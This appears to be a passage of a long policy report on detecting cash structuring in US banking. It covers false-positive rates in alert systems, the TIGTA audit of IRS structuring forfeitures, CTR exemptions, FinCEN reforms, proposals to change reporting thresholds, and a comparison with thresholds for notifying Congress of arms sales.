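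Researchers use simulated data mainly because banks can't publish their customers' transactions. Some simulations are closer to real banking than others. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), for example, uses more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of confidential records at the bank Spar Nord. Even so, a simulation can only reproduce the features its designers chose to model.

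Those features may leave out information an analyst would want. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that a data set from JP Morgan doesn't record whether a customer made a payment online or in person, or what kind of business an account belongs to. Without the type of business, the software can tell a shop from a salaried employee only by their payments.

*AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several employees of Swedish banks, describes other gaps, including criminals who change their behaviour and labels that may be wrong. In a simulation, the researcher knows which payments are laundering because the program created them, but a bank knows only which customers its analysts reported and, occasionally, which ones a court convicted. Unnoticed structuring goes into the bank's records as ordinary banking, so a model trained on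 those records may learn to overlook it. Real criminals may also change their methods after a rule catches their friends, while simulated ones keep following the program.

The most serious obstacle to detecting smurfing may be how few payments one bank can see. Most of the tests assume that the software has every payment, but a bank sees only those that involve its own customers. When Deprez and colleagues limited their method to a single simulated bank's data, which covered on average 7 percent of the relevant network around its customers, the method could not detect smurfing reliably. Pooling the data of the 50 largest simulated banks raised this coverage to 42 percent, which was enough to restore the method's modest performance on the full network. Real banks can share information about customers they suspect, but this kind of pooling would require them to share ordinary payments before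 anyone suspected anything.

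## How many innocent people are caught, and what happens to them?

Most of the people a bank's monitoring software flags for structuring may be innocent, even if the software is right about nearly all the bank's customers. Structurers are rare, so a small error rate among everyone else can produce far more alerts than the structurers do.

### Why a good rule can be wrong most of the time

In an invented example, a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are structuring. Its rule flags 90 percent of the structurers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other customers. A real bank would probably be pleased with a rule this accurate.

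| | Structuring | Not structuring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, so the rule's precision is about 8 percent. An analyst would review about eleven innocent customers for every structurer she found.

More generally, if *p* is the share of customers who are structuring, *d* is the share of structurers the rule detects, and *f* is the share of other customers it wrongly flags, then

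> precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because *p* is so small, precision depends much more on *f* than on *d*. Catching all 100 structurers would raise precision only to about 9 percent, but cutting the wrongly flagged share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent. A rule strict enough to do that would usually miss more structurers. If it caught only 60 of them, precision would still be about 38 percent, but 40 would go unnoticed instead of ten.

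The 1 percent error rate is also an average across innocent customers whose risks differ widely. A salaried employee who rarely handles cash will hardly ever trigger a structuring rule, while a shop that deposits about $9,000 every evening may trigger it constantly. If 2,000 of the bank's innocent customers were cash businesses and they accounted for all 999 false alerts, the rule would flag about half of these businesses.

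The analyst's review can remove many of these mistakes before the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). If she correctly dismissed 95 percent of the false alerts and kept 90 percent of the true ones, the bank would file 131 SARs, of which 81 would be right, a precision of 62 percent. The bank would now miss 19 structurers in total. She can do this only if she has the time and information to recognise an ordinary business, and if the bank lets her close the alert when she recognises one. A bank that files whenever it is in doubt loses most of the benefit of her review.

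### What the published figures can tell us

Companies that sell monitoring software often claim that 90 percent or more of banks' alerts are false. The example above shows that such a figure is possible, but these companies have an interest in making existing systems look bad, and they often don't explain which banks they studied or what they counted as a false alert.

The second omission matters because banks rarely know who was structuring. The easiest way to count false alerts is to include every alert that didn't lead to a SAR, but an analyst may have dismissed a real structurer or filed a SAR on an innocent customer. A better test would be for banks to take a random sample of alerts, including dismissed ones, and investigate each customer thoroughly. That would be expensive, and intrusive for the innocent customers.

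Official figures show how much banks report, but not how often the banks are right. According to GAO, institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. One SAR can list several types of structuring, so this is not a count of reports or people. Some of the activities involved attempts to avoid other thresholds, such as the one for keeping records of funds transfers. In fiscal 2023, institutions filed more than 575,000 SARs about structuring to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR).

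Some of the customers in these reports probably just dislike giving out personal details. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that customers who seem uncomfortable with the CTR's questions sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. The bank may then have to file a SAR, so a customer who wanted to stay out of a government database ends up in it on a more damaging form.

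Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's online portal to access structuring SARs more than 450,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022. Investigators may open the same SAR repeatedly or look up one from an earlier year, so dividing these accesses by the 900,000 reported activities doesn't give the share of banks' reports that investigators use. Most agencies also didn't separately track access to structuring SARs on their internal systems.

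Access is a poor measure of usefulness. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports from the portal in one session without reading any of them, or read a report's key details on the search screen without the portal recording an access. If she opens a report on screen and then downloads it, the portal counts two accesses, but if she only downloads it and her whole team studies it for a month, the portal counts one. Even a perfect count of readers would not show whether a report led to a conviction, cleared the customer or wasted the investigator's time.

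GAO's survey provides some evidence that investigators value these reports. An estimated 88 percent of agencies said they could have used structuring SARs if CTRs had been unavailable, and 60 percent said they could have done so about as efficiently. But the survey is weak evidence about precision, because a report can help an investigator who already suspects someone even if most such reports are about innocent people.

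Most customers whom a bank wrongly reports see no effect. The SAR goes into FinCEN's database, and perhaps nobody ever opens it. But some people whose deposits caught the attention of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fared much worse.

### When a pattern was enough to take the money

Carole Hinders had run a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa for almost 40 years when IRS agents seized her bank account, which held nearly $33,000, in 2013. She said she had heard from her mother that keeping deposits under $10,000 saved the bank paperwork, and hadn't thought it had anything to do with the IRS. Prosecutors never charged her. The New York Times reported her story in October 2014, and that December the government dropped the case and agreed to return the money.

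The IRS could take her money without charging her because the law lets the government seize and keep property involved in structuring. In civil forfeiture, the government brings its case against the property instead of the owner, hence case names such as *United States v. $17,102.03 in Funds*. To get a seizure warrant, an agent has to show a judge probable cause, or a reasonable basis, to believe that someone structured the money. To keep the money, the government has to show that structuring is more likely than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

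The fullest account of these seizures is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who oversees the IRS. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the IRS's criminal investigators used civil forfeiture to seize property worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations based mainly on structuring. By the end of that period, the government had kept $57.5 million and returned $43.7 million, and most of the rest was still being processed.

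Task forces of federal, state and local agencies started most of the cases by looking through the reports that banks had filed. Agents then built their applications for seizure warrants largely on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA reviewed applications or similar documents for 235 cases, and found that:

- 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000;
- 203 listed transactions on consecutive days;
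- 151 listed several transactions on the same day;
- 93 included interviews with bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some cash to stay under the limit;
- 6 showed that anyone had considered an interview with the owner before the seizure.

A shop that deposited its takings of about $9,000 every evening would also show the first two features. A teller's recollection that the customer took cash back is much better evidence, because the shop would have no reason to do that. However, agents had such a recollection in only two cases out of five.

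Some of the records also contained evidence that the customer was not structuring. In 68 cases, the customer had made other transactions above $10,000, as had Dewey Taylor, a liquor store owner whose structuring convictions were reversed on appeal. In 87, the bank had added up the day's transactions and filed a CTR anyway, so the government had received at least some of the reports it accused these customers of evading. Those customers could still be guilty, since a customer may not know that banks add transactions together.

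The agencies choosing these cases also had a financial reason to pursue them. Forfeited money went into a Treasury fund, and agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80 percent of the proceeds. State and local agencies received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million. This incentive doesn't show that any agent seized money in bad faith.

### How many of the owners were innocent?

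TIGTA took a random sample from 431 closed civil cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014, which left 301 cases after it dropped five that didn't belong. It couldn't establish where the money came from in 23 of these. In 252 of the other 278, or 91 percent, it found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. Counting all 23 unclear cases as criminal would lower that share to 84 percent. Of the 252 cases, 210 involved businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

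The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case, although it had no evidence of wrongdoing except the alleged structuring.

Structuring is a crime even when the money is lawful, so the 91 percent is not a false-positive rate, though people often cite it as one. The interviews are better evidence of whether the agents were right about the offence. TIGTA obtained records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them, or 62 percent, the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 required some type of form and admitted deliberately staying under that amount. Many of these owners had probably broken the law.

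In 59 of the 229 interviews, or about a quarter, the owners said they didn't know about any form. If they were telling the truth, they were innocent of structuring, because they couldn't have intended to evade a report they had never heard of. Some owners who did know about a form may also have been innocent if, like Hinders, they thought it was the bank's own paperwork.

The admissions are imperfect evidence. Agents told only five of the 229 owners about their rights, such as the right to remain silent. In 110 interviews, agents didn't reveal until the end that they had taken the money, and in 60 they didn't reveal it at all. Honest owners who thought they were having an ordinary conversation about their banking may have been careless with their answers. But TIGTA found no evidence of coercion in most cases, and an owner who doesn't know what is at stake has less reason to lie.

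So the audit gives no single error rate. Perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the owners interviewed hadn't structured anything, depending on how many of the other denials were true. About nine in ten of the sampled cases with enough information to judge involved no known crime apart from structuring. Agents had already chosen these cases from a much larger number of reports, so the figures don't measure how often a bank's first alert is wrong. If anything, first alerts are likely to be less accurate.

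### Why so few owners fought back

In 54 of the interviews, owners gave what TIGTA considered reasonable explanations, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry or needing cash to buy stock. IRS procedures required agents to consider any realistic defence before the government kept the money, but TIGTA found evidence that agents had done so in only 11 of these 54 cases. In another 30 interviews, owners gave reasons that were often harder to check, such as advice from friends or an unidentified bank employee, worries about their safety, or not wanting to fill out forms.

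That last reason sounds innocent but can come close to a confession. Someone who keeps deposits small to avoid the hassle of a government form intends to avoid the report, whatever he thinks of the government.

An owner who wanted to contest a seizure had to file a claim, after which prosecutors had 90 days to start a court case. Or he could file a petition, which conceded the structuring but asked for some of the money back. The IRS's formula for petitions started with a penalty of 10 percent of the amount structured. An owner who did neither lost everything seized.

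A court decided only one of the 301 cases. The owner won and recovered her legal fees because the government had missed the 90-day deadline. Most of the other owners settled or gave up. An owner who lost in court could forfeit all the seized money, and even a winner might wait a long time to get it back while trying to keep a business open. Owners also knew that prosecutors could charge them separately with the crime of structuring.

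In at least 37 cases, prosecutors appear to have promised not to prosecute as part of the settlement. Uganski Roll-Off Services, the business in the $17,102.03 case, settled on those terms in Michigan. TIGTA could not determine whether prosecutors raised the possibility of criminal charges solely to get a better settlement. But even an owner with a good defence might reasonably give up part of his money to remove a small risk of prison.

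As a result, how much an owner lost often had little to do with how guilty he seemed. The owner of one car dealership denied structuring and said that depositing less than $10,000 was the dealership's routine business practice. The government took about $262,000 and returned none of it. In a case from the same IRS field office, agents had evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. They seized $500,000, and he got $450,000 back.

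In two other cases, officers appeared to have coerced owners into signing away their money on the day of the seizure. One owner, a shopkeeper who spoke limited English, alleged that agents and local police had brought search dogs into his shop, blocked the doors and loudly told him to sign. The IRS denied that he had been in custody. He got all his money back after the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, took his case.

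### The government's defence

The IRS's main defence was that it had followed the law. In *Accounting Today*'s "IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases", Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigation, says his programme "never violated the structuring laws and related forfeiture provisions" and points out that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between lawful and criminal money. Congress wrote the offence that way, and most owners who spoke to agents admitted to the conduct it describes.

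The IRS also pointed to independent checks. A judge had approved the seizure in 282 of the 301 sampled cases, and federal prosecutors handled the negotiations. Seizing the money before speaking to the owner prevented him from moving it. TIGTA accepted that agents shouldn't always have to interview people first, but noted that without interviews, judges had approved the warrants without hearing the owner's explanation. Their approval checked only whether the pattern looked suspicious, which nobody disputed.

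A stronger argument is that some of these owners were probably hiding income. In 39 interviews, owners acknowledged wanting to keep their transactions from the government, and one said he wanted to "stay off the IRS's radar". TIGTA thought many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance. In most of the 231 cases, it found no evidence that investigators had looked for a tax crime, so the absence of tax violations doesn't show that these owners had paid all their tax.

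But this also weakens the government's case for keeping the money. If the pattern suggested unpaid tax, the IRS could have examined the owner's tax returns, which it was unusually well placed to do. Only five of the 301 cases showed any sign of an ordinary tax examination. Agents were stopping at the pattern when it was a fairly good reason to investigate further.

### New limits on seizures

On 17 October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone. According to JD Supra, IRS Commissioner John Koskinen told members of Congress that the agency would seize such money only in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015, focusing its forfeitures on people who structured transactions to hide serious crime.

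The number of IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, then far more steeply to 22 in fiscal 2015, after the new policy. TIGTA reviewed 28 investigations with seizures from around the time of the change, including some that used criminal forfeiture. It considered the government's actions in five inconsistent with the policy, and found no evidence that the IRS had followed it in three more. The IRS disputed the finding on those three, and had not yet defined "exceptional circumstances".

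Returning the money was slower. Starting in June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting people who might have owned forfeited property to petition for it. It had received 454 petitions by the time it responded to the audit. TIGTA argued that the IRS should simply return the $17.1 million to the 231 owners in the audit sample, since people the government had threatened with prosecution might not want to contact it again. In nine of the sampled cases, prosecutors had charged lawful businesses and owners with structuring, and the letters couldn't help them.

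An agency can revoke a policy that it adopted by itself. Four days after the audit came out, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit the IRS's structuring forfeitures, as Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported. Congress put such limits into the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal a violation of some other criminal law or regulation. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days of a seizure. If an owner asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must generally return the property unless a court holds the hearing within another 30 days and finds probable cause.

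This would probably have protected most of the 231 owners, because the IRS can no longer take money on evidence of structuring alone. The hearing also lets owners give a judge their side within weeks. But the limits apply only to seizures by the IRS, and Congress did not change the crime of structuring or banks' duty to report it.

### Why banks seldom exempt businesses they know

Limiting seizures reduces the harm from a false alert, but the bank still has to deal with the alert. Exempting some customers from CTRs could prevent some alerts. If a bank no longer has to file CTRs on a well-known supermarket, the supermarket has no CTR to evade, and its small deposits give much less reason to suspect structuring. The bank must still watch for other suspicious activity.

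In 1994 Congress told Treasury to create broader exemptions, which took effect a few years later. Banks can exempt other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges and certain subsidiaries of those companies. They can also exempt some unlisted businesses, and firms that regularly withdraw cash to pay their staff. For every exempt customer except banks and government bodies, the bank has to file a form with FinCEN once and check every year that the customer still qualifies.

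Representatives of large and regional banks generally told GAO that they seldom used the exemptions because these took more time, cost more and carried more legal risk than filing CTRs. Much of the work of filing is routine. Based on FinCEN's estimates, a CTR costs about $3.40 to file, though some banks put the figure as high as $81. If a bank wrongly exempts a customer, it may have missed every CTR it should have filed on that customer since.

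Unlisted businesses are especially hard for banks to exempt. They can't qualify if more than half their revenue comes from certain activities, including gambling, selling vehicles and transmitting money. A grocery shop may sell lottery tickets and wire money abroad as well as sell food, so the bank has to find out how much it earns from each. Some banks also believed they needed extra paperwork to justify an exemption, although FinCEN had said notes in their existing records could be enough.

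Many smaller banks and credit unions said that too few of their customers qualified for exemption. The exemption for listed companies is fairly simple, but only about 6,000 companies are listed on the two main American exchanges, while CTRs from fiscal 2023 identified nearly 11 million business customers. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that this exemption can cover only a small share of the businesses that handle cash.

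The exemptions also do little for the people most at risk of a false structuring alert. An unlisted business must frequently make cash transactions above $10,000 to qualify for one. A shop that deposits $11,000 every Friday might qualify, but one that never deposits more than $9,500 would not, even though its deposits look more like structuring.

Officials at three federal law enforcement agencies supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants and petrol stations. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused CTRs, either in this way or by raising the $10,000 threshold, and FinCEN agreed. Law enforcement accessed CTRs involving restaurants, food shops and petrol stations less often than average, which suggests that exempting more of these businesses would deprive it of relatively little useful information. However, the exemption would give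 money launderers a good reason to buy an established restaurant, so banks would still need to notice when an exempt customer's deposits no longer matched its trade.

### What would make a monitoring programme effective?

The October 2025 guidance on near-threshold deposits gave banks less reason to file SARs just to satisfy examiners. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changing how regulators judge a bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN (2026) says the existing rules contain no standard for judging whether a programme is effective.

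*National Law Review's FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a proposed test under which a bank would have to establish a suitable programme, keep it up to date as its risks changed, and carry it out "in all material respects". The bank would also have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN acknowledges that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, and that an effective programme need not prevent every minor one.

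If a bank had set up its programme properly, regulators would generally take serious action only for a "significant or systemic failure" in running it, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. An analyst could then close the alert on the shop with less fear that one wrong decision would bring a penalty. The proposal would also reward banks for giving law enforcement highly useful information and for using new methods that demonstrably work.

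This should make banks less inclined to file reports just to protect themselves, but the proposed test doesn't measure how often they are wrong. A bank could design a reasonable programme, carry it out faithfully and still have only 8 percent of its reports be about real structurers. To do better, it would need to know which reports those were, and only investigators can tell it that.

*Mondaq's FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) also criticizes the proposal for leaving out changes to SARs and CTRs and greater openness from law enforcement about how it uses them. It argues that the proposal should be judged by whether banks produce better-targeted reports and law enforcement gets better at disrupting financial crime, not by whether banks and examiners disagree less.

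The other banking regulators issued a matching proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve published its own in July. *Morrison Foerster's The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the regulators' rules as proposals in late October. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, banks will have 12 months before the new rules take effect.

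## Would a higher or lower threshold reduce the problem?

The threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR) has stayed at $10,000 since Treasury set it in 1972, but inflation had cut its real value by roughly 86 percent by 2023. According to GAO, $10,000 in 1972 had the same buying power as about $72,880 in 2023.

This probably helps explain why institutions filed 20.9 million CTRs in fiscal 2023, up from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002. Better software also increased the number, while the shift from cash to cards probably held it down.

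### The case for raising it

If the threshold had kept pace with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs in every fiscal year since 2014. Raising it only to $20,000 would have cut filings in fiscal 2023 by 65 percent. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) reports that FinCEN estimated the effect of doubling the minimum amounts for both CTRs and suspicious activity reports (SARs) on filings in 2018. CTRs would also have fallen by 65 percent, but SARs by only 21 percent, presumably because most suspicious activity already involves more than twice the minimum.

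These estimates count existing reports and assume that customers wouldn't change their behaviour. Some people with slightly more than the new limit would probably split their cash to stay under it, so the number of CTRs might fall further.

Supporters of a higher threshold also point out that law enforcement agencies use few of the reports. In fiscal 2023, agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the CTRs that institutions had filed over the previous ten years. That figure understates use because it compares one year of access with ten years of reports. Over the whole decade, agencies accessed 5.4 percent of the reports through FinCEN's portal, and 7.6 percent of the oldest ones, from fiscal 2014. Neither figure counts access through agencies' internal systems, but most CTRs have probably never helped anyone.

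A higher threshold would save banks only part of what they spend on reporting, because they would still have to file SARs. GAO reported in 2020 that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018, and that reporting of all kinds made up 28 percent of the cost on average. Casinos would see the largest percentage drop in CTRs, since many of theirs are for amounts close to $10,000. Gaming industry representatives told GAO that a casino usually needs seven to 12 hours to review and add up one day's CTRs.

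However, a CTR's dollar amount is a poor guide to whether investigators will want it. In fiscal 2023, they accessed about 3.4 percent of CTRs above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below it. A $20,000 threshold would have removed nearly two-thirds of the filings, but also more than half of those that investigators accessed, because small CTRs are so numerous.

The type of institution is a better guide to whether agencies use a report. Agencies accessed 9.8 percent of recent CTRs from money services businesses, compared with 2.7 percent of those from banks and credit unions. GAO wants FinCEN to study which reports go unused before FinCEN decides what to cut.

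### What investigators would lose

An estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. Many officials said that the CTR requirement is useful even when no report is filed, because criminals who change their behaviour to avoid it are easier to catch. A drug dealer who could deposit $100,000 in one visit without a CTR might attract less attention than one who has to make 11 deposits of about $9,500.

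This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weaker one for keeping it at $10,000. If the threshold were $30,000, a dealer with $100,000 would still have to split it into at least four deposits, and each would look more unusual in an ordinary customer's account than $9,500 does. The loss would be greatest for sums between $10,000 and $30,000. The man with $27,000 could deposit all of it at once, and the bank would have no pattern to notice. The bank might still file a SAR, because a salaried employee doesn't normally have $27,000 in cash, but that would depend entirely on its judgement.

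Homeland Security investigators told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the figure, which matters in any structuring prosecution. This is presumably partly because $10,000 has been the rule for half a century, so many people have heard of it. Regular increases for inflation could make this problem permanent.

The agencies offered less evidence of results. The IRS's criminal investigators opened about 35 cases a year from CTRs between fiscal 2020 and 2022, while institutions filed roughly 18 million CTRs a year. Most agencies don't track what their CTRs lead to, and they more often use them to add to an existing investigation than to start one, so the figure of 35 understates the benefit. But agencies don't bear the cost of filing, so they have little reason to give up a report that might be useful. In the same survey, about half of the agencies thought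 a lower threshold would help them.

### A lower threshold on the southwest border

FinCEN has tried a much lower threshold in a few places. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions from $200. Many people earn more than that in a week, so the order covered a great deal of ordinary business, such as cashing pay cheques. Affected businesses challenged it in court. FinCEN later raised the threshold to $1,000. It reissued the order in September 2026, and the current version runs until 1 March 2027.

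The order covers selected postal areas in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties. According to National Law Review (2026), a business there must report each cash transaction from $1,000 to $10,000 within 30 days, as well as filing its usual CTRs for transactions above $10,000. A wilful violation can bring a civil penalty of $71,545, or the amount of the transaction if that is larger, up to $286,184. A business that deliberately failed to report a $1,000 money order could therefore owe more than 70 times that amount. Partners and employees who took part can also be liable.

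Aiming a low threshold at money services businesses makes some sense, since investigators use their CTRs more than CTRs from any other kind of business. But those CTRs covered transactions of more than $10,000, and a report of somebody cashing a $1,200 pay cheque is probably much less useful.

The order also leaves several ways around it. It doesn't apply to banks, so someone with $9,000 can skip the money transmitter and deposit the money at a nearby bank, where the threshold is still $10,000. He could also drive to a money transmitter outside the listed postal areas. Doing either to avoid the report may be a crime, but the business he avoids won't know about it. Each order lasts at most 180 days, so someone who isn't in a hurry could also wait to see whether FinCEN renews it.

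These gaps make it hard to judge the order by the number of reports. A fall in reported transactions could mean that the order drove cartel money away, that the same money moved to a bank, or that honest customers went elsewhere to avoid showing identification. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to compare the covered businesses with nearby banks and money transmitters, and look at transactions just below $1,000 as well as above it.

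### Proposals to change the thresholds

The main proposals in Congress would raise the threshold to $30,000. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025) would do this for CTRs and for the cash reports that car dealers, jewellers and other businesses file. It would also raise the minimum for SARs from $5,000 to $10,000, or from $2,000 to $3,000 for some institutions. Treasury would adjust the figures for inflation every five years and round them to the nearest $500. If prices rose by 15 percent over five years, the CTR threshold would become $34,500.

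The bill would leave the threshold for reporting cash carried across the border at $10,000, so a traveller would have to report $27,000 at the airport but could then deposit it without the bank filing a CTR. It would also require Treasury to review the aggregation rules. ICBA (2026), the trade association for community banks, reported that a House committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026. The committee sent it to the full House in March.

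Senators John Kennedy and Tim Scott introduced a similar bill, the STREAMLINE Act, in October 2025. It would also raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). In the announcement from Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), Scott argued that the law should root out financial crime without hindering everyday Americans.

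Treasury may act before Congress does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel on 15 September 2026 that the administration was moving towards relaxing the reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). Treasury might also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS. This would help a shopkeeper who has deposited her takings at the same branch for 20 years. It would also make old accounts more valuable to launderers, who could pay long-standing customers to deposit cash for them.

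Treasury has also dropped a plan to lower the thresholds for two other rules. One requires financial institutions to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more. The other, the Travel Rule, requires them to pass certain details about those transfers to the next institution that handles the money. In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering both thresholds to $250 for transfers into or out of the United States, and the Federal Reserve joined it in proposing the recordkeeping change. FinCEN had argued that criminals were increasingly moving money in smaller amounts, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026).

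The agencies withdrew the plan in November 2026, and both thresholds remain at $3,000. Their stated reasons were that more than five years had passed and that the cryptocurrency industry, which the plan also covered, had changed. But the plan had also drawn nearly 3,000 public comments, some of them seriously critical. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that some commenters warned the lower threshold would burden small institutions, make it harder for people to send money to relatives abroad, and push customers towards services with less oversight. If they were right about the last point, a lower threshold could leave the government knowing less about some transfers than before.

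Treasury is therefore considering higher thresholds for the whole country while keeping a very low one in a few border areas. These policies conflict less than they seem to. A low threshold mostly burdens innocent people, so it is easier to justify in a small area where a larger share of the cash may belong to criminals. This reasoning does not establish that the share on the border is large enough to justify the low threshold there.

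### Where would the splitting go?

Whatever the figure, people can look it up and stay below it. The table shows how many transactions they would need.

| Reporting threshold | To avoid a report on $27,000 | To avoid a report on $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (the first border order) | About 135 | About 5,000 |
| $1,000 (the current border order) | 28 | 1,001 |
| $10,000 (the general rule) | 3 | 100 |
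| $30,000 (the bills in Congress) | 1 | 34 |
| $72,880 (the 1972 figure in 2023 dollars) | 1 | 14 |

A threshold of $30,000 would eliminate structuring of sums up to that amount, because they would not require a report. This would mostly help people with modest amounts of lawful cash. Carole Hinders, the Iowa restaurant owner, had less than $33,000 in her account when the IRS seized it, so she would rarely have had enough cash to require a CTR. But someone with $1 million could avoid reports with only 34 deposits instead of 100.

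Banks' false alerts would probably fall too. If a bank tripled the $7,000 to $10,000 band it uses to look for structuring, making it $21,000 to $30,000, the shop that deposits about $9,000 every evening would no longer trigger alerts. A supermarket that deposits $28,000 a night would trigger them instead. But about two-thirds of CTRs are for $20,000 or less, which suggests that far fewer honest businesses have takings just under $30,000 than just under $10,000.

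The best way to find out whether people had simply moved to the new limit would be to look for bunching, the economists' term for an unusually large number of cases just below a cut-off. A bank would normally expect fewer deposits at larger amounts. Suppose the numbers at other sizes suggest that it should receive 800 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month, but it receives 1,100. The extra 300 are a rough estimate of how many deposits people kept small to avoid the report, although some may reflect a preference for round numbers. Because the estimate doesn't identify which deposits those are, a bank can use it to measure structuring without accusing any customer.

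If Congress raised the threshold to $30,000, the extra deposits below $10,000 might simply move to just below $30,000, and the structuring would continue in larger amounts. If those deposits disappeared and few turned up just below $30,000, the change would have removed much of the structuring. FinCEN would need records from the banks to tell which had happened, because its own CTRs mostly leave out transactions that stayed below the threshold.

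A more radical option is to remove the threshold. When GAO asked representatives of 13 banks and credit unions which change would reduce their burden most, seven chose replacing CTRs with SARs and six chose sending FinCEN data on every cash transaction, without a form. Either change would end structuring to avoid CTRs, because a deposit's size alone would no longer determine whether it was reported.

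Relying on SARs alone would remove criminals' reason to split their cash, so banks would have to recognise suspicious deposits without splitting as a clue. Most agencies said they could have used SARs if CTRs had been unavailable, but those SARs came from a system in which criminals were still trying to avoid CTRs. Sending FinCEN data on every transaction would keep the information and save banks the paperwork, but it would give the government a record of even $40 cash withdrawals. Most of the privacy groups and think tanks that GAO interviewed already objected to collecting personal details for transactions above $10,000.

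## Do military decisions face the same problem, and how far does the comparison with banks hold?

Military organisations also use size to decide who has to review a decision, and much of what they do is too small to trigger that review. American arms sales abroad are the best-documented example. Congress must hear about large sales in advance but not about most small ones, and the officials who arrange the sales can influence the size of each one, much as a bank customer can with deposits.

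### When Congress must hear about an arms sale

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. In a foreign military sale, the Department of Defense buys them on that government's behalf. In a direct commercial sale, the foreign government buys directly from an American company, which needs an export licence from the State Department. In both cases, the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress before completing a sale that reaches a certain value. The table shows the thresholds in force in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

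| What the buyer gets | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment, such as aircraft and missiles | $25 million | $14 million |
| Any defence articles or services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction (foreign military sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Certain firearms (commercial sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |
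| Length of notice | 15 days | 30 days |

The State Department also tells two congressional committees about major sales informally before it sends formal notice. A member who has serious concerns can then place a hold, and the department generally waits, although the law doesn't require it to. Holds matter because Congress has never blocked a sale by the formal method, a joint resolution of disapproval. A sale below the thresholds needs no notice, so members may not learn of it in time to object.

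The Pentagon's rules for adding up foreign military sales are narrower than a bank's rules for adding up cash. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Policy Memorandum 24-29, 36(b) Congressional Notification Update* (2024) applies the threshold to each letter of offer, the document that sets out a sale, together with any later amendments. If a country outside the favoured group orders $13 million of missiles and then amends the order to add $2 million more, the $15 million total requires notice to Congress. If officials instead write separate letters for $13 million and $2 million, neither reaches the threshold. A bank using the same method would add up the deposits in each account but not across all of a person's accounts.

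As with the $10,000 threshold for cash, inflation has made these figures stricter than Congress intended. Transparency International U.S.'s *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales* cites a congressional task force's finding that nobody has adjusted them for inflation since 2003. IANS's *US last year cleared $330 billion in arms sales* reports a State Department official's warning, at a House hearing in March 2026, that outdated thresholds and procedural delays could push partners towards other suppliers. At the same hearing, the committee's senior Democrat accused the administration of "systematic contempt for Congressional oversight".

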